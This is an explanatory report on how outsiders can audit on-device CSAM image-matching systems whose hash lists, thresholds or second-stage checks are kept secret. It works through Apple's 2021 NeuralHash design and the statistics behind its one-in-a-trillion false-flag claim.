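# Auditing on-device matching systems when part of the pipeline is secret

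## Matching pipelines and what is kept secret in them

On-device matching searches the pictures on a phone or computer for illegal images without first sending them all to a company's server. Software on the device compares each picture with a list of known images, or a trained model classifies what the picture shows, and a match can lead to a report to the authorities. Most such systems look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

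Image matching began on servers. According to *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing abuse cases, Facebook, Twitter and Reddit check their users' uploads with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool for recognising known images. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) defines end-to-end encryption as encryption in which only the sender and the authorised recipients hold the keys. It prevents matching on the server because the company cannot see the pictures it carries. Checking pictures on the phone before they are encrypted makes matching possible again.

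People disagree fiercely about whether that is a fair compromise. In *Bugs in our pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024), a group of fourteen computer scientists and cryptographers, call it bulk surveillance because it searches the private files of whole populations without a warrant. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022), two technical directors in British intelligence, see no reason why engineers could not build it safely for many uses. Pressure for more of it is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down abuse images, hosts *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA* (2026), which asks the government to consider mandatory CSAM detection on all devices.

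Companies do not publish everything about on-device matching systems, so a user, regulator or researcher who wants to know whether one works as its maker promises has to audit it without seeing all of it.

### One photo, step by step

A matching pipeline is the sequence of steps from a user's image to a report. For example, a phone might check a user's photo of a welder at work before backing it up.

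The phone computes a perceptual hash, a short code designed so that images that look alike get equal or close codes. The computer scientist Hany Farid builds a toy version: Farid, in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021), averages the red, green and blue values over the whole picture. The welder comes out as (92, 88, 73) and a picture of a sunflower as (155, 153, 17). Resizing the welder might shift the code to (91, 88, 73). The distance between two codes is

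d = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

which gives 1 for the welder and its resized copy and about 106 for the welder and the sunflower. Software declares a match when d falls below a similarity threshold. A generous threshold catches more altered copies and also more innocent pictures. Three averages are far too crude for real use, and Farid's next version cuts the picture into 36 blocks and keeps 108 numbers.

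The phone then compares the code with a hash list, the stored codes of known illegal images. The companies get these codes from organizations that can legally keep the images, chiefly the Internet Watch Foundation and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, because in many countries merely possessing such images is a crime.

Some designs set a match threshold, the number of matches an account must reach before the company learns or reviews anything about it. The company may then apply a second-stage check, which is a further hash or classifier run only on items the first stage has matched. A human reviewer then looks at the material, and the company reports it if it is illegal. Levy and Robinson write that NCMEC received 29.4 million reports in 2021. Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC that year and passed 20,038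 to local police.

| Step | Ordinary server scanning | On-device matching |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or classify the image | Server | Phone |
| Compare with the hash list | Server | Phone, or server, or split between them |
| Apply the match threshold | Server | Phone or server |
| Second-stage check | Server | Usually server |
| Human review and report | Company staff | Company staff |

The column matters because a phone is in its owner's hands. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a study of software that labels the origin of images, contrasts data centres, which have many layers of protection, with ordinary computers, whose owners can replace, modify or debug any program. Phones resist tampering better than ordinary computers, but Abelson and colleagues warn that whatever part of the scanner runs on the device may become public, along with its list. The same exposure can help an auditor,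 because a determined outsider can extract and study the code on a phone, whereas the company can change the code on its server overnight without anyone outside noticing.

### Known images and unknown ones

A perceptual hash finds only pictures close to one already on the list, because it measures the likeness of whole images without identifying what they depict. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, illustrates the two resulting errors with hamburgers. Two very similar photos of different hamburgers may match, which is a false positive. Two very different photos of the same hamburger should not match, so a scanner would miss a second picture from the same scene of abuse if nobody has listed it.

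A collision occurs when two images that look different get the same hash, or hashes close enough to count as a match. Collisions can happen by accident, and people can also make them on purpose.

A classifier is a trained model that sorts images by type, including images nobody has seen before. Levy and Robinson describe models that weigh nudity, apparent age and body position. Such a model can wrongly flag a parent's picture of a toddler in a paddling pool, which shares two of those features with abuse material, and can miss a sixteen-year-old victim who looks like an adult. Levy and Robinson say hash matching has very high precision, but they expect classifiers always to produce significant numbers of false positives, which is why companies usually have human moderators review the results.

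Phones already carry milder classifiers. The UK Government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, from June 2026, criticised phones' existing nudity detection for not covering the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps. By September, the UK Government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* promised legislation to turn such filters on by default until users prove they are adults. These filters block images, and the announcement does not call for them to report anyone. A false positive is therefore less serious, but an auditor has much the same difficulty finding out what the model responds to.

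### What companies keep secret, and why

Four parts of the pipeline are commonly secret: the function, the list, the threshold and the second stage. The reasons differ.

The main worry about disclosing the hash function is evasion. Levy and Robinson expect that placing a hash function on phones would let people reverse engineer it and find ways around it sooner. The other worry is crafted false matches. Researchers have shown that harmless images can be altered to match, and someone could send such images to a victim or use them to overwhelm the reviewers. Hash functions are also kept secret for commercial reasons. Microsoft provides PhotoDNA only under a nondisclosure agreement, though the people who ran the outside tests described later obtained it anyway.

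The list is kept secret partly for a legal reason that no company can waive. Nobody may give an ordinary auditor the images it derives from, so the auditor sees at most a column of hashes. Even the hashes are sensitive. Farid lists non-reversibility, the practical impossibility of rebuilding a picture from its hash, among the properties that let organisations share hashes of illegal content. But Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, found that hashes from four well-known functions reveal recognisable features of the original faces, and they advise treating hashes almost as carefully as the pictures. A public list would also help an offender learn whether investigators already know of a given image.

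The reason to hide a match threshold is that a person who knows it can stay under it. Knowing the similarity threshold also gives a hint about how much alteration defeats the match. The second-stage check is useful largely because it is secret. Someone who has studied the function on the phone may craft a harmless picture that matches there, but would also have to fool an unknown second function. Apple's 2021 design relied on this secrecy.

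Security engineers object to such secrecy because they have held, since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote on ciphers in 1883, that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows its design. Abelson and colleagues want every security-relevant detail of a scanner open to audit, including the algorithms. Kerckhoffs's principle applies poorly to perceptual hashing, though. The owner of a cipher can change its key after a leak, but a perceptual hash function has no such key, and replacing it means recomputing the whole list from images that only a few organizations are allowed to hold. Levy and Robinson know of no real-world attack on perceptual hashing in more than a decade of wide use, but this is limited reassurance because those systems ran on servers and successful evasions go undetected.

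### Five kinds of claim

An auditor will mostly encounter five promises from companies about these pipelines: that the system is accurate, that the list holds only what it should, that every user gets the same version, that the software does nothing else, and that the company runs the system as described.

Accuracy can't be tested until its unit is specified. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the system wrongly matches. Ofcom's May 2026 glossary defines it as false positives divided by all truly negative cases, but a case may be a pair of images, an image or an account. Suppose a function wrongly matches one pair in a billion and the list contains a million hashes. Each innocent photo is compared with all million hashes, so the rate per image is about one in a thousand. An owner of 10,000 photos would get about ten false matches. If a single match were enough to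 trigger review, nearly every such account would be reviewed. With a threshold of 25 matches, about one in 20,000 would be, if the errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful because people take bursts of nearly identical photos.

Claims about the list are harder to check, because accuracy on test images doesn't show what else is on it. A government might pressure the curators, or an insider might add or remove entries. Levy and Robinson think it more likely that a body with wider duties would quietly, and even lawfully, extend the list to other material, such as terrorism images. Curators also make mistakes, and Levy and Robinson count on human review to catch images wrongly classed as abuse.

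Auditors also need to check whether every phone has the same list, because a clean list on the auditor's phone doesn't help a dissident whose phone received a different one. They can compare copies from many phones, but the copies may differ for innocent reasons. Levy and Robinson expect that some designs would send each device only part of the list, possibly a random part, to save storage. Lists also change, and Abelson and colleagues think that a determined adversary might force daily updates. A claim that all phones have the same list therefore has to name a date and allow for such variation.

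A list that contains only what it should does not guarantee that the software does nothing beyond matching. Hawkes and colleagues cite research in which a scanning algorithm concealed a second purpose, such as recognising faces. Software that does only what was promised can also be changed later. Abelson and colleagues argue that only the lack of a software update keeps a scanner for still images from extending to voice or text.

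The last question is how the system is actually used, including everything that happens on the server. Studying the design cannot establish whether a person reviews each match before a report is sent, or whether the threshold in force is the advertised one. Abelson and colleagues cite EncroChat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers. French and Dutch police took over its update server and used it to push out a modified version, so users' trust in the original app did not protect them.

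### What an auditor may be allowed to see

Auditors with the weakest access see only documents: design papers, test reports and answers to a questionnaire. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), part of the British scheme treated later, outlines an examination of this kind. Applicants would describe any layered processes and the role of human review, and would have to supply false positive rates. On the main performance question, they would earn one point for internal results on limited data, and would need independent verification and broad testing to earn five. A senior person must sign the application, but Ofcom concedes that this does not guarantee that the application is complete or accurate. Some developers cannot answer fully because they built their tool without seeing the data.

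In a black-box test, the auditor feeds inputs to the system and observes the outputs without seeing how it works. This gives direct evidence of errors, but only for the inputs tried, so the test would almost certainly miss a hidden function that responds to one face in a million. A match threshold may also hide individual matches from the tester. Because the target images are illegal to hold, an outsider can look for false positives far more easily than for missed matches.

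White-box access means access to the code, model weights and parameters. The auditor can then run the function at will and read the rules that surround it. However, reading a neural network's weights does not show in plain terms what the network recognises. White-box access also does not guarantee that the code the auditor examines is the code running on people's devices. Reproducible builds partly solve this second problem, because anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical program file and can compare it with the one in use.

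Proofs and attestations let an auditor check a particular statement without revealing the secret. The basic tool is a commitment, a published value that fixes a secret object so that nobody can later swap it unnoticed. Levy and Robinson suggest a Merkle tree for the hash list. The curator runs every entry through a cryptographic hash, whose output, unlike that of a perceptual hash, changes completely with the smallest change of input. The curator then combines the results in pairs, hashes them again, and repeats this until one value, the root hash, remains. Altering any entry alters the root. If the curator publishes the root, two users can confirm that their lists have the same one, but they can't tell from it whether the images behind the list are illegal. A zero-knowledge proof can go further, by showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the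 data.

Remote attestation is a statement, signed by a device's hardware, that identifies the program the device is running. *Media Integrity and Authentication* notes that Android phones and iPhones already offer services of this type. Attestation doesn't show that the program is trustworthy, so someone must still have examined it. A statement signed by a phone covers only that phone, so for the second-stage check the auditor would also need one signed by the company's servers.

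## Apple's 2021 photo-matching design: which promises an outsider could check

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud Photos. Abelson and colleagues describe this as the first concrete design for on-device matching. Apple never switched the system on, but it is still a useful case for auditors because Apple wrote down seven requirements for it and offered a way to check most of them.

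Apple described the design in several documents. *Expanded Protections for Children* (Apple, 2021) outlines the pipeline for general readers, and *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the cryptography. *Security Threat Model Review* (Apple, 2021), published the following week, lists the seven requirements and describes parts of the pipeline that the earlier documents left out. In it, Apple said that users should not have to trust Apple, or any group of organisations under one government, to be confident that the system worked as advertised.

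### One photo through Apple's pipeline

The phone would first run NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash function, on each photo to be uploaded to iCloud Photos. It would not hash any photos if the owner had turned iCloud Photos off. A photo would match only if its hash was identical to a listed hash.

In Apple's design, the list on the phone is blinded, meaning that Apple disguises every entry with a secret number, α. For each listed hash x, Apple takes a corresponding point H(x) on an elliptic curve and multiplies it by α. A computer can do this easily, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover α from the result. Apple stores α·H(x) in a table, in a cell that x determines, and fills the empty cells with random values. Every phone receives the table and the point L = α·G, where G is a fixed public point.

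For a photo with hash y, the phone looks in the cell where y would sit and finds some point P. (The real table allows each hash two possible cells.) The phone then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

Q = β·H(y) + γ·G

S = β·P + γ·L

The phone derives an encryption key from S, uses it to encrypt a packet called a safety voucher, and sends Apple the voucher and Q, but not S. If y is on the list, then P = α·H(y), and so S = αβ·H(y) + αγ·G = α·Q. Apple knows α, so it can compute S and decrypt the voucher. If y is not on the list, S looks random to Apple, and Apple can't decrypt the voucher. The phone doesn't know α, so it can't tell whether y is on the list.

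The voucher contains the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy, under a second layer of encryption. One key opens this layer for all of an account's matching photos. The phone splits that key into shares and puts one in each voucher. In Apple's example, a secret is split into a thousand shares, any ten of which can rebuild it, while nine reveal nothing. Apple expected to start with a match threshold of 30. The phone would also send some synthetic vouchers, which open like matches but contain only noise, so that Apple could not count the real matches of an account below the threshold.

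Once an account exceeded the threshold, Apple's servers could access the derivatives of the matching photos. Apple would compare these with the known material using a second, independent perceptual hash, and its reviewers would look at any matches this confirmed. If they agreed that the pictures were CSAM, they would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC.

### Seven requirements and the checks Apple offered

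| Requirement | Apple's promise | Check on offer | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source image correctness | Only CSAM images went into the list | Intersection of lists from two jurisdictions; audit on Apple's campus | An auditor, or a participating child safety organisation |
| Database update transparency | Nobody can change the list secretly | List ships only inside the operating system; published root hash | Any user, relying on researchers who have read the code |
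| Matching software correctness | Photos are compared with the list and nothing else | Code inspection | Security researchers |
| Matching software transparency | Nobody can change the matching software secretly | Software ships only inside the operating system; published match threshold | Security researchers; any user, for the threshold |
| Database and software universality | Nobody can give chosen accounts a different list or program | One signed operating system worldwide; root hash | Users comparing phones; security researchers |
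| Data access restriction | Matching reveals only CSAM | Published protocol and proofs; code inspection of the vouchers | Cryptographers; security researchers |
| False positive rejection | The process will not falsely flag accounts | Match threshold, Apple's own tests, second hash, human review | Researchers, for the threshold only |

Apple could not check the source images because it was not allowed to hold them. It therefore assumed that a curator's list might include images that did not belong there, through error or coercion, and kept only hashes that organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied independently. In the proposed audit, each organisation would attest to the full list it had sent, without revealing the hashes or the images. Apple would then prove to the auditor, in a secure room on its campus, that it had intersected and blinded the lists correctly. Bhowmick and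 colleagues had designed the protocol so that a trusted third party who knew the unblinded list could certify the table.

An auditor who did this would learn that the published root hash belonged to a table built only from entries that both sides had submitted. Users could not check this alone, because a phone can't distinguish random filler from a real entry. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla pointed out in *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, on Educated Guesswork, that Apple could put real values in the empty cells instead of filler. Apple also promised a check that there had been no "additions, removals, or changes", but the auditor would have to accept some omissions because the protocol drops a small number of entries that do not fit into the table.

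The auditor would not learn what the listed images show. In Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, Rescorla objected that two governments could agree to put each other's targets on their lists, and asked which foreign organisation Apple would use. Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. They also warned that an illegal image can share its hash with an innocent picture that somebody wants to find, so even honest curators would approve the entry. Apple's answer was human review, under which a smuggled entry would lead to no report unless someone also coerced the reviewers into flagging that picture. This makes abuse harder, but an outsider cannot check what Apple tells its reviewers.

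The root hash was Apple's main evidence that nobody had changed the list secretly. Apple would publish the hash for each version of the operating system, and a user could compare it with the one shown in the phone's settings. A mismatch would expose a substituted list. A different hash in a new version would show that the table had changed, but not which entries Apple had added.

Universality is harder to establish because the cryptography doesn't enforce it. *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, 2026) builds a formal model from Apple's protocol in which the company supplies each phone's list as a separate input, and nothing requires the lists to be equal. The promise therefore depends on Apple sending everyone the same software. Even if the lists were identical, Apple might not treat all users the same way. Educated Guesswork describes how Apple could put every country's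 targets on one worldwide list and then sort the matches by country on its servers. Users comparing root hashes would see nothing wrong, although the audit would catch any entry that lacked support from two jurisdictions.

Code inspection suits the two software requirements best. A researcher who understood the matching code could confirm that it reads only the blinded list and runs only during uploads to iCloud Photos. The threshold is especially easy to verify because the phone makes the shares. If the code splits the key so that 30 shares are not enough to rebuild it, Apple's servers can't open an account at 20. But an inspection covers only the version inspected. Apple said it might change the threshold after gathering more data, and Rescorla thought Apple could easily extend the scan to photos that never leave the phone, since reviewers need only the visual derivative. Researchers might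 notice such a change after release, but they could not prevent it.

Apple had mathematical proofs for the data access requirement, which Pinkas (2021) evaluated and confirmed in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*. The proofs establish that Apple learns nothing about photos whose hashes are absent from the list it loaded. They do not show that the list contains only CSAM, so Canetti and colleagues suggest a more exact promise, that Apple learns nothing about images whose perceptual hashes do not match those of the images Apple selected.

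Canetti and colleagues also found a leak that had gone unnoticed in years of public argument. To save space, Apple stores photos with convergent encryption, which derives the key from the file itself, so two people who upload the same file produce the same encrypted copy. Suppose Alice sends Bob a picture that matches the list, and both back it up. If Bob's account passes the threshold, Apple can read his copy and then see that Alice's account holds the same file, even though she has only one match and the threshold was supposed to protect her. The leak arises from combining the protocol with Apple's storage system, so Pinkas was not wrong to approve the proofs, but an auditor who examined the matching protocol alone would have missed it.

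### Whether researchers could inspect an iPhone

Apple supported most of its claims about the phone by repeatedly saying that security researchers could inspect the code, as they could for any other security claim about iOS devices. It argued that a single software image distributed worldwide was inherently auditable.

In Educated Guesswork, Rescorla doubted that this gave much assurance. Most of iOS is not open source, so researchers have to work out what it does from the compiled code. Apple had not published the details of NeuralHash, which they would need to verify the system, and it had not historically welcomed people who reverse-engineered its software. He also noted that even if someone has checked that the version Apple distributes actually computes the root hash, a tampered phone could still display the expected value. To rule that out, an examiner would need to read the phone's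 memory without relying on the phone's own software, and even the storage chip contains a processor that could return false data.

Abelson and colleagues recount that outsiders took only about two weeks to extract a version of NeuralHash already present in iOS 14; a later section covers what they found. This supported part of Apple's case, because it showed that determined researchers could get at least one important component out of an iPhone without Apple's help. But they had recovered a pre-release version, and extracting one function is much less work than showing that nothing else in the operating system accesses the photos.

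Rescorla observed that Apple could make evasion harder by hiding NeuralHash better, but that this would undercut its claim that anyone could verify the system. Apple chose openness, at least in principle, for the parts on the phone and secrecy for its servers.

Apple's proposed audit never got far enough for anyone to judge it. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* reported on an internal memo that promised an independent auditor, and noted that Apple gave no date for publishing the root hashes. Canetti and colleagues write that Apple never specified the details of the audit. Rescorla was surprised that it required a visit to Apple's campus, when a zero-knowledge proof (covered below) might have let anyone check the list.

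### The second hash

Apple's first public summary describes a single matching process followed by manual review and does not mention a second hash. *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021), an assessment by a computer vision professor whom Apple had shown its test material before the launch, does not mention one either. The second hash appeared in the threat model document, and Apple emphasised it to reporters after NeuralHash had been extracted and the first collisions produced.

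Apple intended the second hash only to reject crafted false matches before a reviewer saw them, in case an attacker planted enough of them on a victim's phone to exceed the threshold.

None of the seven requirements gives an outsider a way to check the second perceptual hash, which runs on a server. Apple's promise of code inspection covers only "device-side" claims, and the published root hash covers only the encrypted list on the phone. The second hash needs its own list, because NeuralHash codes can't be matched against the output of a different function. Rescorla worked out that the child safety organisations would have to produce that list, either by computing the second hashes themselves or by sending Apple visual derivatives of the originals. Both the list and the function would be secret, and Apple could change either without outsiders seeing.

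### What follows if the second hash can only reject

An outsider can still say something about false positives, by treating the second hash as a veto. Take an account with no illegal pictures. Let A be the event that it wrongly exceeds the match threshold, and B the event that the second hash wrongly confirms the matches. The account reaches a reviewer only if both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

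The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1, so it requires no information about the second hash and does not assume that the two hashes are independent. If tests showed that at most one innocent account in a million wrongly passes the threshold, then at most one in a million would reach a reviewer, even if the second hash on Apple's servers confirmed every match.

An outsider who has not seen the second hash can claim that the combined error rate is no higher than the NeuralHash rate, but cannot calculate it by multiplying the two error rates. Multiplying one in a million for NeuralHash by one in a thousand for the second hash gives one in a billion, but this is correct only if the second hash wrongly confirms one in a thousand of the accounts that NeuralHash has already wrongly flagged. The rate among those accounts could be higher, because the pictures that NeuralHash wrongly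 matches may be the ones that the second hash wrongly matches too.

The argument assumes that the second hash is only a filter. The vouchers partly ensure this, since the servers cannot decrypt the visual derivative of a photo that did not match. But in 2021 Apple could still read photos stored in iCloud, as Educated Guesswork noted, so it could technically have run the second hash, or any other function, directly on them. If a match found that way could start a review, the first-stage rate would no longer limit anything. End-to-end encryption of the stored photos would prevent Apple from scanning them this way.

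The bound holds even if the second hash doesn't run every time. If Apple skipped it for a week, the chance that an innocent account reached a reviewer would rise to P(A) but no higher. Apple would lose the benefit of the second hash, and nobody outside the company would know. The first stage does have to apply every time, but an outsider is in a better position to check that because the phone's own code enforces the threshold.

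A more serious limit is that the small value of P(A) holds only for accidental matches. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion, a figure examined in the next section. Educated Guesswork calls the procedure behind it fairly reasonable for accidental errors but useless against an attacker. Someone who can plant 31 crafted pictures on a chosen phone makes A almost certain for that person. The inequality's upper bound on the chance of reaching a reviewer is then close to 1, so all the protection before human review comes from P(B given A), which depends on the secret function. An outsider therefore doesn't need to see the second hash to bound the risk from accidents, but has to trust it against attacks, which are the reason Apple built it.

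The veto doesn't protect against a corrupted list either. If curators in two countries have listed a protest photo, a copy on a phone is a correct match, and a second hash of the same original would confirm it. A server filter that kept only one country's targets would satisfy the veto premise, since it only rejects matches, but would still violate universality.

### Missed matches

The second hash can also increase the number of missed matches, and can never reduce it, because an account with illegal pictures reaches a reviewer only if it passes both stages. A second hash that rejected everything would produce no false positives, but no account with illegal pictures would reach a reviewer.

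Apple published test results for false positives but no false negative rate. Forsyth called that rate "moderate" without giving a number, yet was nearly certain that the system would identify anyone who tried to store many known pictures. Both can be true because the system identifies someone only after their matches reach a threshold. If NeuralHash recognised 70 percent of listed images in the altered forms people actually keep, someone with 100 of them would produce about 70 matches, far over the threshold, while someone with 35 would produce about 25 and not be identified.

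Other parts of the design also cause missed matches. The table omits some entries, and a synthetic voucher may replace a real match, although Rescorla, writing in Educated Guesswork, expects this to shift the effective threshold by only a match or two. His post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* discusses a remark, made by the person who extracted the function, that different devices compute slightly different codes for the same picture. Because Apple's matching requires exact equality, Apple would have to make the results consistent or list every variant.

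An ordinary auditor could not measure any of this, because the test requires real abuse images. A child safety organisation could, but the audit Apple outlined covered only how the list was put together.

### For and against keeping the second hash secret

Apple has a strong though limited case for secrecy, because attackers who had both functions could look for pictures that fool both. A function that never leaves a server is much harder to steal than one on a billion phones. If it did leak, Rescorla noted, Apple could replace it and have the child safety organisations recompute their hashes without changing anything on users' phones. According to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of reactions from that week, a false alert would also require access to NCMEC's hashes, more than 30 colliding images and a way of getting all of them onto the target's phone. The hashes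 are easier to get than that suggests, because anyone who has a listed image can compute its hash.

The main objection is that the second hash helps only if pictures that collide under NeuralHash are unlikely to collide again, which nobody outside can check. Different-looking outputs are no evidence of this. Rescorla gives the example of a second function that scrambles the output of the first, so that every code looks new but all the old collisions remain. He guessed that Apple's function resembled NeuralHash but used different features of the picture. Work cited by Abelson and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since image changes that confuse one perceptual hash tend to confuse others, and researchers have trained algorithms to evade combinations of classifiers.

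There is also evidence that a second check can work. 9to5Mac reported that Brad Dwyer of the computer vision company Roboflow had easily told apart the two images in a published collision. But those images were made to fool only NeuralHash. Roboflow considered it unclear how hard it would be to make an image that fooled both functions and the human reviewer. It also objected to a system whose resilience depended on keeping the list and the server's model secret.

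Apple could have partly answered the objection by publishing two things, but it offered neither. Rescorla suggested statistics on how often the two hashes fail together, which would tell an attacker little. Readers would have to trust Apple's numbers unless someone independent had run the test. Apple could also have published a commitment to the second function and its list, so that it could not replace them unnoticed.

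### Withdrawal, and the position in 2026

The plan met immediate opposition, and New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* records that its technology institute joined more than 90 other civil society organisations in urging Apple to abandon it. Critics worried more about pressure from governments than about the arithmetic. Apple had promised to refuse any request to add other material to the list. Abelson and colleagues replied that Apple had yielded to governments before, by moving Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company and by removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store. An audit of the software or the list cannot establish how a company will respond to such pressure.

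Apple delayed the launch and abandoned the plan in 2022, so it never published a root hash for a working system, and no auditor ever certified a list. Canetti and colleagues knew of no plan to revive the system. *CSAM-Streit* (Nicolas, 2026) reported in July that Apple's phones warn users about nude images but that the company does not check iCloud content for CSAM.

The abandoned plan later became evidence in a lawsuit against Apple. Two plaintiffs using the names Amy and Jessica sued in 2024, alleging that images of their childhood abuse had circulated on iCloud for years while Apple declined to use available technology to find them. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026), they wanted to represent about 2,680 victims and sought $32.8 billion and an order compelling Apple to change iCloud. Apple told the court that it had dropped NeuralHash to avoid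 creating security and privacy risks for users.

In July 2026 Judge Noël Wise, of the federal court in San Jose, dismissed the case. She held that Apple was protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. She also held that federal law does not require the company to use existing tools or develop new ones to find CSAM on its cloud service. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported that she thought the responsibility lay with lawmakers, and Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* quoted her as writing that the victims "deserve better". The plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again, but were considering an appeal. West Virginia's attorney general sued Apple separately in February 2026 over CSAM on iCloud,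 and that case was still pending in July.

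## Apple's one-in-a-trillion claim: what testing can establish about rare errors

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be lower than one in a trillion. Nobody could test that figure directly, because a tester would have to run about three trillion innocent accounts through the system without a false alert, by a rule explained below, and Roboflow put the number of Apple users at just over 1.5 billion. Apple instead tested single photos and calculated the account figure from the results, so an auditor has to check both the test and the calculation.

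Apple also made the claim in two versions. Its threat model document gives no time period, while its public question-and-answer sheet, quoted in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026), puts the chance at less than one in a trillion "per year". The version without a period is stricter, because false matches accumulate over the life of an account, and it is the one that follows from Apple's published numbers.

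### From single photos to whole accounts

To measure NeuralHash's false-match rate, Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with hashes of NCMEC's collection. Three matched, and human inspection confirmed that the matches were false. In a separate test, none of about 500,000 adult pornographic images matched. Apple then based its calculation on a higher rate than it had measured, one false match per million images. It described this safety margin as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one, which is closer to one and a half orders of magnitude.

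Let n be the number of photos in an innocent library, p the false positive rate per image and t the match threshold. If every photo has the same chance of a false match, and no photo's result affects another's, the number of false matches X follows the binomial distribution. The chance of reaching the threshold is

P(X ≥ t) = Σ (n choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from t to n

When n is large and p is tiny, the Poisson distribution gives practically the same answer and needs only the average number of false matches, λ = n·p:

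P(X ≥ t) ≈ Σ e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!, summed over k from t upwards

At one error per million, a library of one million photos has λ = 1. With t = 30, the first term of the sum is e⁻¹/30!, or 0.368 divided by 2.65 × 10³², which is about 1.39 × 10⁻³³. The remaining terms add only 3 percent, for a total of 1.4 × 10⁻³³. The probability is so small because thirty separate errors have to occur in the same library.

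| Photos in the library | Average number of false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁹³ |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 1 million | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ |
| 5.8 million | 5.8 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 million | 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The chance rises to one in a trillion only at about 5.8 million photos. Apple wrote of accounts exceeding the threshold, and if that means 31 matches rather than 30, the figure is about 6.2 million. Rescorla wrote in Educated Guesswork that readers could use Apple's figures to calculate the library size it had assumed, but he did not do so. If Apple picked the lowest threshold that met its target, it assumed between 5.4 and 6.2 million photos. That fits Apple's statement that it had assumed every library to be larger than the largest one in existence.

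A threshold set for the average user can fail badly for someone who takes many more photos. In *Obfuscated Apples* (2021), written before Apple published its threshold, the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis worked backwards from the one-in-a-trillion claim. Lewis guessed a threshold of 10 and an average account that adds 1,278 photos a year, which implied an error rate of one per 2,858 images. At that rate, a parent who takes 50 photos a day would have a 6 percent chance of exceeding the threshold within a year. The guesses were far from Apple's real numbers, but the danger was real, and Apple avoided it by basing its calculation on the largest library. This leaves a wide margin for smaller libraries. A threshold of 15 would keep the chance of a false flag below one in a trillion for a library of one million photos, and a threshold of 8 would do the same for 100,000.

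### What the photo tests support

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the tester would probably have seen at least one error, so 3/n is the 95 percent upper limit on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

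For Apple's 500,000 adult images, the limit is 6 per million, six times the rate Apple called its worst case. If the true rate for such images were exactly one per million, Apple would have had a 61 percent chance of seeing no errors. It would have needed three million adult images without a match to exclude that rate. This sixfold difference matters little, because an account with a million adult images and an error rate of 6 per million would have about a 2.6 in a trillion chance of reaching 30 matches.

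The larger test supports much more. With three errors observed, the upper limit comes from the value of λ at which three or fewer errors would occur only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.05

The solution is λ ≈ 7.75, so the upper limit is about 8 per 100 million images. Apple's assumed rate of one per million is about 13 times that limit, so it was conservative for photographs and a list like those used in the test.

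Both conditions are hard for outsiders to check. Lewis, in *Revisiting First Impressions* (2021), objected that Apple had not disclosed what its test photos showed or how many hashes it had compared them with. Without the number of hashes, nobody can convert the result to a list of a different length. However, Apple planned to ship only the hashes that appeared on both NCMEC's list and another organisation's, so its list could be no longer than NCMEC's.

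The trials must also be independent. If the 500,000 adult images came from 50,000 photo sessions, and pictures from one session tended to match or fail together, the test would be equivalent to only about 50,000 trials and the upper limit would be near 60 per million.

Apple promised that any later change to the threshold would keep the probability of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. If Apple had replaced its worst-case error rate with the upper limit of 8 per 100 million, the formula would have allowed a threshold of 12 for a library of 5.8 million photos. Apple could then have advertised the same probability, but with much less room for mistakes in the assumptions.

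Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote a 2023 European Commission report that estimated PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". To confirm that rate, a tester would need about 150 billion independent trials without an error, or 1,500 times as many photos as Apple used. WhatsApp users would take 33 days to upload that many at the 2017 rate that Lewis cites, 4.5 billion photos a day.

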